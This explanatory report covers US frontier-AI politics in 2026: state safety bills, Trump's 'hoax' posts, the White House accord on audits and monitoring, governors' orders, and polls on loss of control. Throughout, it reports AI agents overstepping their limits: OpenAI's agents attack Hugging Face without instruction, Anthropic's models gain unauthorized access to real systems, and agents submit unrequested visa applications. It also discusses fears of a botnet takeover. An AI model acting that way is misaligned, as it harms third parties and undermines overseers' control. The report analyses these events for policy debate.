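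Anthropic supports the independent model evaluations in the Massachusetts bill, and Google and OpenAI oppose them. OpenAI wrote to Finegold and the committee on August 18 and 19 to urge Massachusetts to copy Illinois instead, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. Pritzker had signed the Illinois law, the strictest frontier law in the country, less than two months earlier, but the Massachusetts bill would be stricter. Curi thought OpenAI might change its position again, as it had just done in California.

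### Do states pass only what developers accept?

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that through June 2026 the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. New York's statute seems to fit this pattern. According to its findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and a law was necessary because not all of them disclosed enough.

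The history of audits also supports the claim. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), SB 53 once required independent audits starting in 2030, but the bill's author dropped them to address opponents' concerns. New York's legislators also dropped audits from their bill. A year later, Illinois legislators passed an audit requirement almost unanimously, with OpenAI and Anthropic in favor.

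But the two companies' support does not prove that they decided the outcome, because a company that expects a bill to pass has good reason to endorse it and try to influence the details. Some provisions also survived with no sign that the industry wanted them. Technology companies had six months to lobby Hochul, and she still kept the 72-hour deadline, a fifth of the time California allows. She also gave the state a regulator that can add to companies' reporting duties. These gains for the bill's supporters were much smaller than their losses.

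The claim describes governors better than legislatures. California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite opposition from leading developers, and New York's passed a ban on deploying dangerous models. In both states the governor removed the part the industry disliked most. Newsom vetoed the whole bill, and Hochul agreed to sign only with amendments. A governor who plans to run for president, or who worries about companies leaving, has more reason to listen to the industry than a legislator with a safe seat does.

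Developers also disagree with one another. Anthropic cautiously supported SB 1047 and now supports evaluations that OpenAI opposes, so a state can often find at least one leading company that supports stricter rules. If the Massachusetts committee keeps the evaluations while OpenAI and Google still object, and Governor Maura Healey signs them into law, that would be the clearest counterexample so far. If OpenAI changes its position first, the law would pass with its consent, and it would be hard to tell whether the state had persuaded the company or waited for it.

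## The September 2026 dispute between the president and the governors

Until September 2026, AI developers had mostly reacted to safety bills that legislators wrote. That month, the heads of the leading American laboratories said the industry should slow down and that they needed the government's help to do it. President Trump called the danger a hoax. Several governors, most of them Democrats, argued that states would have to act instead.

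### From a resignation to the "hoax" posts

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. In posts on X, he accused both companies of racing toward AI that improves itself. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely fear it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

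Coxon did not think existing models could do this. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told CNN the worst they can do is hack into something and damage infrastructure. He feared a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making models do what their developers intend), publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That figure mostly reflects how worried one well-informed person is, because nobody can calculate it from past cases.

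Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that argued for slowing down because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how alignment fails. Researchers could learn a great deal from today's models, he argued, so an extra year or two would now be useful.

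Amodei wanted each company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so the evaluators could check training as well as finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to providing this access, and he called on governments to require it of other companies. He did not propose to halt training, but he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. He also wanted governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

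Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the essay and promised to admit evaluators too. So did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by a commentator who writes as Alberto. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk agreed, but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about loss of control, since the Hugging Face attack began inside a company's own tests.

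Trump responded on Monday, September 14. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes his post calling "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax. The same day he called Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and they agreed that people were too alarmed about AI.

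That Thursday, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, rejected the word "hoax" in a speech at an AI conference in Pittsburgh. On Friday, Newsom signed his order on kill switches and audits and urged House Speaker Mike Johnson to call Congress back from recess to pass a safety bill.

### Testing the president's argument

Trump's main claim was that the danger is invented. But OpenAI's agents broke into another company without being instructed to, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. These incidents show that developers can temporarily lose control of a model, but not that AI will destroy humanity, which is a forecast about systems nobody has built yet.

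Johnson defended Trump by narrowing the claim, saying the president had denied only that everyone would be dead in ten years (Raw Story, *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk*, 2026, citing MS NOW). Trump may well be right about that, but even a small chance of everyone dying would justify precautions. The narrower claim is also no reason to oppose incident reports or audits, which respond to things that have already happened.

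Trump left some room for precautions. On the call with Huang, he said that "we have to be a little bit careful" and act "prudently" without stopping an industry, according to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*. Amodei does not want to stop the industry either, but he and Trump disagree about how much care is enough and whether the law should require it. Trump disagrees more with Coxon, who suggested a temporary ban on improving models.

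Trump also suggested that the people asking for guardrails were the same ones who had warned about climate change, which he calls a hoax too. The comparison doesn't help his case, because the evidence that humans are warming the planet is very strong. Forecasts of human extinction from AI have much less evidence behind them, so a skeptic would do better to stress that difference. The comparison also doesn't fit some of the people concerned, such as John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana who is not a climate campaigner and who worried that week about AI becoming "an independent species".

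Trump and Vice President JD Vance both questioned the executives' motives. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Vance told reporters that the companies' requests felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to the fuller version of the Associated Press story in Business Standard. These suspicions conflict, because companies that want to use regulation against competitors must expect to survive it, and they would have no selfish reason to ask for regulation they expected to bankrupt them.

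Vance's suspicion is the more plausible one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, has had two profitable quarters in a row and is preparing to go public. A slowdown could protect its lead. But Karpf proposes to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power, which is an argument for outside regulation.

Financial interest is also a poor explanation for Coxon's warning. He had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He may have wanted attention or influence, but he had given up his stake in Anthropic's share price. Huang, by contrast, sells chips, and the industry would buy fewer of them if it slowed down. Stocks slipped that Monday morning on the prospect of a slowdown. Anyone who dismisses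 Amodei's warning because of his financial interest would have to dismiss Huang's reassurance for the same reason.

Trump's best argument was about China. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the American lead shrinks. Amodei admits it would be hard to check whether China was complying with any agreement. His proposal therefore combines a slowdown with limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Whether this is enough depends on how far ahead the United States is. Trump says it is leading "by a lot", and a larger lead would make a slowdown less harmful.

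Trump also claimed that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. Alberto reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Amodei's essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep an American monopoly. This is some evidence against Trump's claim, though Chinese officials could dislike the chip controls and still welcome a slower competitor.

Finally, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". As proof, he said his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. A president can act against a company he is worried about, but however smart he is, he first has to know that something is wrong. OpenAI took more than a week to realize that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, and no federal law required it to tell the government once it did. A statute would also remain in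 force after the president left office, unless it was repealed.

### Disagreement in Washington

The administration had treated AI as dangerous three months earlier. In June 2026, after a postponement, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says that Trump had eliminated the Biden administration's "overreaching and harmful" AI policies.

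Thirty days of access could help a utility fix its software before criminals get hold of a model that is good at hacking. It would help much less against a model that escapes during its developer's own tests, perhaps months before release. Companies can also decline, because the order only encourages them to take part.

That same month, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models for 18 days. The ban is hard to reconcile with the idea that all the dangers are invented, but it is consistent with the narrower view that AI is dangerous in the hands of foreign governments and criminals but will not act against its makers. If the administration held that narrower view in September, the word "hoax" expressed it poorly.

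Many Republicans in Congress did not repeat the word "hoax". Raw Story, again citing MS NOW, reports that more than a dozen said they took the risks of AI seriously. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said it was not a hoax and that whoever told the president it was should look at what Anthropic had seen. Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina, who is usually close to Trump, also disagreed with him. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called the president's stance "the least popular position in America", a comment more about voters than about AI. Kennedy came closest to describing loss of control, which he called "The Terminator risk".

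Legislators can agree that a danger is real without committing to much action. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri went further than most of his party. He had already introduced a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, to create a federal program for evaluating advanced AI, and he opened an investigation into OpenAI. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, held a briefing for lawmakers with outside experts and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A Republican who thinks Trump is wrong could still vote against Sanders's bill.

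The House recessed that week until after the November elections. It had passed a bill on the electricity costs of data centers but nothing on frontier models. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said "We need to act now", but his party controlled neither chamber.

### The accord of September 29

Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and signed a one-page document with six of them: Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that others, including Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, attended without signing. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

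The companies promised four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them and sees that problems get fixed

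The accord commits each company to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Hacking or unintended access is a fair description of what happened to Hugging Face. Trump had therefore signed a document about preventing loss of control two weeks after dismissing warnings about it, although he could reply that he had denied only an AI takeover.

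On paper, the accord's outside audit is broader than the one Illinois requires, because it would assess whether safeguards work, while an Illinois auditor checks only compliance. But Illinois makes companies publish a summary of their audit and can fine them for skipping the audit. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the company's own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. A company could hire a lenient auditor, and the public might never find out.

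The accord also fits poorly with Trump's own argument that executives ask for regulation to help themselves. If they do, they should not be the ones who write and enforce the rules. Yet *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and Trump afterwards praised the industry for its "tremendous self-policing".

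The signers agreed in the accord that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This sentence could matter more than the rest of the accord because a member of Congress who wants to require audits can cite it as something the president signed, although the word "may" does not commit anyone to codifying the steps.

The companies have done some of what they promised. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he credited the accord with advocating similar steps across the industry. That credit is generous, since the accord does not promise evaluators employee-like access. He also called for a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. He praised the White House for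 agreeing with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small version of the international coordination he had proposed in September.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days, until February 1, 2027, to make recommendations.

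The name comes from an executive order that Trump signed on the day of the accord, telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. This could confuse the debate over safety, because researchers use "superintelligence" for systems much more capable than people. In the White House's vocabulary, the ban on superintelligence that Sanders wants would be a ban on all AI. Shamik's *'Accuracy in language'* reports that in late November Trump criticized a Fox News host for using the old term and claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new one mandatory.

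Clayton has sounded much more like the governors than like Trump's posts. On October 17 he told Lara Trump, the president's daughter-in-law, on her television show that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He said the Force was considering whether to make developers report incidents, and gave the example of a recent discovery that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He also rejected the idea that a company can escape responsibility because its system acted on its own.

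This is a shift in how a senior official describes the problem. When agents file visa applications that nobody asked for, that is a mild loss of control, and Clayton treated it as something companies must report and fix. But his Force can only make recommendations. Trump would probably need Congress to impose a general duty to report incidents, unless he relied on the Defense Production Act, as Biden did for the reporting rule that Trump revoked.

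The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that its job is to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters. These are all people misusing AI, so the task force has little to do with models acting against their developers' wishes.

The Justice Department's new unit may matter more to the states. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the department's memo makes the unit its main contact with Clayton's Force. The unit also takes over the work of the task force that Attorney General Bondi set up in January to challenge state AI laws. The lawyers who advise Clayton on federal rules will therefore also help decide whether to sue California over its rules.

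### The governors' case

The governors argued that the danger is real, that the developers themselves want rules, and that states must act because Washington has not. Wes Moore, Maryland's Democratic governor and chair of the National Governors Association, made this case in early October. CBS News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* reports that he called the White House meeting a "billionaire boys club" and asked who in the room had been arguing for more transparency or guardrails.

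In his speech, Shapiro said that the "very real concerns" people express about AI are not a hoax, according to the Irish Times. His wording blurs the difference between people being concerned and the danger being real. Their concern might be about jobs or electricity bills, and even a sincere fear of losing control of AI would not prove that it will happen. Newsom made the stronger argument because his order cited incidents.

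The developers' requests only partly support state action. Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators, which a state could do. He also opposes broad preemption of state laws, as Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But Altman said companies would need the government's help with "international coordination", and no governor can negotiate an AI agreement with China. The best evidence that states can work with the developers is the Illinois law, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported and Governor JB Pritzker signed.

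The claim that Washington had not acted was largely true, if acting means passing a law. The June order and the accord were both voluntary, and the accord came after Shapiro and Newsom had spoken. Moore had seen the accord and said it did not make the governors' work unnecessary. Clayton's later interest in mandatory reporting supports Moore's view, since the administration would not need to consider requiring reports if the voluntary promises were enough.

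Federal inaction does not show that states can regulate AI effectively. CBS News notes that states have limited power over a technology that spans the country and the globe. California's rules in practice reach frontier models everywhere, so this objection applies more to smaller states acting alone. If Maryland passed a strict law, a developer could leave that state more easily than it could leave California.

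Critics can also accuse the governors, especially Newsom and Pritzker, of positioning themselves for the 2028 presidential race. Moore says he is not running, though he was up for reelection in November. Ambition gives governors a reason to exaggerate the danger, just as a coming share sale gives Amodei one, but the Hugging Face attack was still real. Ambition is more useful for predicting which measures governors will choose, because an ambitious governor has more reason to sign something popular and visible than to draft technical standards for audits.

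The charge that governors lack expertise is harder to dismiss. Moore admitted that parts of an AI order he signed in 2024 are "antiquated now". The federal government has intelligence agencies and national laboratories that can study a dangerous model, and most governors have nothing comparable. Newsom partly addressed this by telling his officials to consult outside experts. The objection also applies to Trump's alternative of relying on a smart president, who would need the same experts.

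### What the governors ordered

CBS News counted five states whose governors had issued orders or taken other steps on AI in the month before early October: California, Illinois, Maryland, Oregon and Virginia. Newsom's order deals directly with loss of control. Moore's September order sets rules for data centers, and his 2024 order covered how Maryland's own agencies use AI. *Governors take major actions on AI* (Teale, 2026) reports that Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, also tightened standards for data centers. CBS News does not describe the steps that Illinois and Oregon took.

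A data center standard can reduce noise or protect other customers from higher electricity bills, but it does not affect whether developers can control the models running inside. Governors still have good reasons to start with data centers. States have clear authority over land use, which even the White House's March framework would leave to them, and many voters dislike the buildings. Republican governors, including Spencer Cox in Utah and Greg Abbott in Texas, have also started with data centers.

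Moore has also tried to get governors of both parties to agree on rules for AI itself. He recruited Mike Braun, the Republican governor of Indiana, to help develop a common framework, and in November a bipartisan group of governors published joint principles.

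## What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Four national polls from September and October 2026 partly support Senator Kevin Cramer's claim that no position in America was less popular than the president's on AI. About two-thirds of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and about as many thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate it. The number who feared losing control of AI is less certain, because the share who gave alarmed answers ranged from a third to four-fifths depending on the question.

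### The autumn polls

CBS News and the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, the week of Trump's "hoax" posts. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and their views did not closely follow party lines. The poll had a margin of error of 2.5 points.

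In a Politico survey of more than 2,000 adults that month, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization, ran a poll from September 24 to 28 and published it on October 8. It dealt more with what people wanted from government, including whether government should keep AI under human control (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)). *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) gives the results by party.

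ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from Ipsos's randomly recruited panel from October 9 to 13, with a margin of error of 2 points. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covers the questions about risks, and a fuller version under the same title in The Pulse of NH adds those about regulation and trust.

| Poll and answer | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
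| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP-NORC: "extremely" or "very" important that government keep AI under human control | About 80% | Most | Most | Fortune |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos: high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | Most | Most | ABC News |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos: federal government not doing enough to regulate AI | About 67% | 80% | 54% | The Pulse of NH |
| Politico: at least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity | About 67% | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | Landymore |
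| AP-NORC: AI is developing "too fast" | 64% | 76% | 54% | Pointer |
| Politico: AI is advanced enough that development should pause | 48% | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters | Landymore |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos: high risk of human extinction | 33% | 40% | 24% | ABC News |

### What each question measures

The 80% figure on human control measures what people want the government to do, not how likely they think it is that AI will escape. Someone who considers nuclear plants perfectly safe can still call it very important that the government prevent a meltdown. Respondents also didn't have to choose between goals, because they could call every one on the list important. About as many gave the same rating to protecting the country's workforce. About half gave it to promoting innovation and slightly fewer to competing with China, so people did distinguish between goals to some extent. AP-NORC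 asked about a goal, not a means of reaching it, so a politician cannot honestly cite the 80% as support for a kill switch or an audit.

Questions about pace are vaguer, because people can think AI is developing too fast for reasons that include jobs, schools, electricity bills and extinction, and a single answer of "too fast" could cover more than one of them. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He also brought up the film *The Terminator* and said he didn't know where AI would end up.

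The share of Americans who say AI is moving too fast also depends on which answers a poll offers. In February, 63% told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, nearly the same as AP-NORC's 64%. But *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) also reports that 16% were not sure. In AP-NORC's poll, the three answers about pace account for 99% of respondents, so hardly anyone was undecided. Among people who gave an opinion, about 75% said "too fast" in Pew's poll and 65% in AP-NORC's. The seven months between the polls might explain part of this difference.

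The hacking question is the closest to the Hugging Face attack, but it covers both AI agents acting on their own and a criminal using AI to break into a bank, so the 73% includes people worried about misuse as well as loss of control. The answers are also not much of a forecast, because AI had already hacked secure systems by October.

In the same poll, ABC found that 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. This is a worry about dependence rather than losing control of AI, because people could come to depend even on models that do exactly what their developers intend.

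### How many people fear extinction

Most of the difference between Politico's two-thirds and ABC's one-third probably comes from which answers each figure includes. Politico's figure includes everyone who chose "moderate" or higher. ABC's includes only people who saw a high risk, and it seems to combine two answers, since 聯合新聞網's *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*, a Chinese-language account of the Post's coverage, gives it as "high or very high". Someone who thinks there is a moderate chance of extinction would be included in Politico's figure but not in ABC's.

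In a third survey, 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was "likely" to make humanity extinct, according to Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. *The Argument*, an online magazine, ran the survey from May 29 to June 3, before the Hugging Face attack.

None of these words corresponds to a fixed probability. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance of extinction above 10%, could reasonably call it unlikely. He could also call it a high risk, because people often use "risk" to mean how bad something would be as well as how likely it is. Most people would call a flight with a 10% chance of crashing high-risk.

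The answers at the ends of Politico's scale are easier to interpret. According to Landymore, 17% of Americans were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, and 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. That leaves about 60% in between, so a pollster can make either the worried or the unworried look like a majority by changing which of the middle answers count as worried. Even "almost certain" is ambiguous, since someone can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity without expecting it to happen.

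Many Americans who don't see a high risk of extinction from AI still want more regulation. In the ABC poll, about two-thirds of adults said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and one-third saw a high risk of extinction. Even if everyone who saw a high risk also wanted more regulation, they would make up only about half of those who wanted it. A legislator therefore doesn't need to convince voters that AI might kill everyone to win their support for a safety law. But many of those voters may be thinking of chatbots or layoffs, and might be satisfied with a law that did nothing about loss of control.

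### Slowing down or pausing

The polls also produced different answers about what to do next. CBS found that most people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, while 48% of Politico's respondents agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify an outright pause. Politico's opposing option was to continue development for the sake of AI's potential benefits, which 40% of Trump voters and 28% of Harris voters chose. People who would have preferred a slowdown might have chosen either option or neither.

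A year earlier, Future of Life Institute (2025) found more support for a pause, with just under two-thirds of adults backing an immediate one until safety was proven. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI and organized a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, so it had an interest in a high number. The condition "until safety is proven" probably raised support, because it gives a reason for the pause, presents it as temporary, and makes opposing it sound like a vote for unsafe AI. Events do not easily explain the higher figure, because the survey came before both the Hugging Face attack and the developers' own calls for a slowdown.

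### The size of the party gap

In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The poll's 2-point margin of error applies to the whole sample. The margin for a comparison between two parties is larger, because each party is only part of the sample and both percentages are uncertain.

Suppose that three in ten respondents were Democrats and three in ten were Republicans, which would be about 760 people each. ABC put several of its questions to only half the sample, so it is safer to assume that this was one of them and that each party had about 380 people. The margin of error for the gap, at the usual 95% level, is then:

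1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 380 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 380) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 points

The 16-point gap is well outside that margin, and the true gap is probably between about 9 and 23 points. If the full sample answered the question, the margin is about 4.6 points. Weighting the sample to match the population makes these margins slightly larger, but chance would be a plausible explanation only if each party had about 60 respondents or fewer. The 6-point gap between Democrats and independents is less certain. Assuming groups of equal size, it is larger than the margin if everyone answered the question but smaller if only half did.

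The parties differed on extinction, but they differed more on economic inequality. ABC found that 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality, a gap of 30 points. The gap was 13 points on losing the ability to make decisions without AI. Inequality has long divided the parties, and people may have applied their existing views to AI.

Politico found a smaller gap, with 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters seeing at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. The two groups were equally likely to be "almost certain". Politico grouped people by their 2024 vote and ABC by party, and these groups are not identical. Still, Republicans seem to have been more reluctant to call the risk high than to admit that it exists. Trump voters were the more worried group in May 2023, by 70% to 60%, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s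 future, 61% of Americans say*, so fear of AI is not inherently Democratic.

AP-NORC found a 22-point partisan gap on the pace of AI, larger than the gap on extinction. Even if the poll had included only 300 people from each party, the margin of error for that gap would be about 7 points. An earlier YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist*, conducted from May 29 to June 1, found much closer agreement, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying AI was advancing too quickly. Trump's "hoax" posts came between the two polls, but they may not explain the difference, because much else happened in that time and the pollsters used different methods.

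Even the direction of the age gap differed between polls. In AP-NORC's poll, 70% of people under 30 said AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of people over 60. In YouGov's spring poll, adults under 45 were more relaxed, with 28% saying the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. A campaign that relied on only one of these polls could easily target the wrong age group.

Majorities of both parties called it highly important that the government act on human control of AI. Agreement may have been wide partly because the question was easy to agree with. More than half of Republicans also said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, which is harder for them to agree with because it implies criticism of an administration that most of them support.

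### Jobs or loss of control

People can say they worry about all of AI's dangers when they rate each one separately, but a few pollsters have made them choose. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, a July 2026 article from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that works on technology policy, reports that voters leaned toward economic disruption when asked whether that or AI falling out of human control worried them more. The article gives no percentages for this question, so the lean could be slight or large.

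The result fits the other polls. In ABC's survey, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, about twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. That comparison slightly understates concern about loss of control, since extinction is only its most extreme outcome. AP-NORC's respondents rated human control and protecting workers about equally, but they did not have to rank them.

A forced choice shows which of two worries is bigger, but not how big either one is. Someone terrified of both job losses and rogue AI could give the same answer as someone who is mildly concerned about layoffs and thinks rogue AI is silly. The two fears can also overlap. The foundation's article links economic change to the question of who is in charge, and argues that for workers, being in control means having a say over their careers. If some respondents understood "control" that way, the two options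 were not distinct alternatives for them.

Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that managed potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. This question comes closer to the argument in Washington because it set safety against the president's best reason for speed. But "careful" is an attractive word, and the question did not mention the possible downsides of caution. The margin might well have been smaller if pollsters had said that a slowdown would let China take the lead.

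### Worry and salience

Political scientists call how much an issue matters to people its salience, as distinct from their opinion about it. The best evidence on AI's salience comes from *The Argument*'s survey, in which 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would end humanity, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought AI was likely to end humanity but didn't name it as one of their top two issues.

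Only about 2% of voters, therefore, both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top two issues. Another 4% ranked AI that high but did not think extinction was likely, so most of the voters who cared most about AI were probably thinking of something other than extinction. These figures are rounded, so the split is approximate.

The obvious explanation is that many people who call extinction "likely" do not believe it firmly enough to act on it. It is easy to agree with an alarming statement in a survey. But the title's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. A person who ranks AI third, behind the cost of living and health care, may care about it but would not list it when asked to name two issues. Others may be very afraid of AI but vote on other issues because they think politicians can do nothing about it. Theusch, the truck driver, told the Associated Press that there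 was nothing he could do to control it.

The survey also predates the summer's attack and the September dispute, so the 6% could have grown since. The autumn results do not show whether it has, because people may call something a high risk or an important government goal without it changing their vote. Low salience makes opposing a popular safety bill less politically risky for legislators than the polls suggest.

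### Trump and the parties

AP-NORC found that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. In the ABC poll, two-thirds disapproved and 30% approved. Disapproval was 92% among Democrats and 75% among independents.

Much of this may be disapproval of Trump in general. In the April poll by the same three organizations (Ipsos 2026), 37% approved of his performance as president. His approval was 33% on Iran, 27% on inflation and 23% on the cost of living. His 30% on AI in October is within the range of those issue ratings, so Cramer's description was an exaggeration, at least if the April ratings are a fair guide to October.

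Republicans' answers are more informative, because they have less reason to criticize Trump automatically. Among those who identified with his "Make America Great Again" movement, 80% approved of his handling of AI. Among other Republicans, 49% approved and 50% disapproved. About six in ten Republicans support the movement, so roughly two-thirds of the party approved overall. Since 54% of Republicans also said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, at least a fifth must have held both opinions. These voters like the president but want more regulation than he does, so Republican legislators could support a safety bill without losing them.

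Democrats gained little from Trump's unpopularity on AI. The Pulse of NH reports that 26% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 19% trusted Republicans more, and 49% trusted neither. That 7-point lead is outside the margin of error, even if only half the sample answered the question. In April the parties were practically tied, with 23% trusting Democrats more, 21% trusting Republicans more, and 39% trusting neither in an AP-NORC poll, according to Pointer.

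Two polls from April show how much the "neither" option matters when people are asked which party would handle AI better. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports that nearly all registered voters picked a party, with 51% choosing Democrats and 46% Republicans. A few days later, Ipsos asked adults which party they "trust to do a better job" on AI and let them answer "both equally" or "neither". In that poll, 19% chose Democrats and 18% Republicans, while 11% said both and 51% neither. More people chose "neither" on AI than on any of the ten other issues listed, including reducing corruption in government (44%).

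So Fox News' figures mostly reflect which way people lean when a pollster pushes them. Partisan loyalty probably decides many of those answers. Either party could still win over a lot of voters on AI, although people who answered "neither" might just as easily feel contempt for both parties as have an open mind.

### Confidence in government and the companies

Many Americans want the government to regulate AI but doubt that it will do so well. In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,064 adults from May 13 to 15, two-thirds thought federal policy would not ensure that AI was used appropriately (CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026)). That includes 47% who said it "probably" would not and 20% who said it "certainly" would not. Most Democrats and independents shared this doubt, while Republicans were divided.

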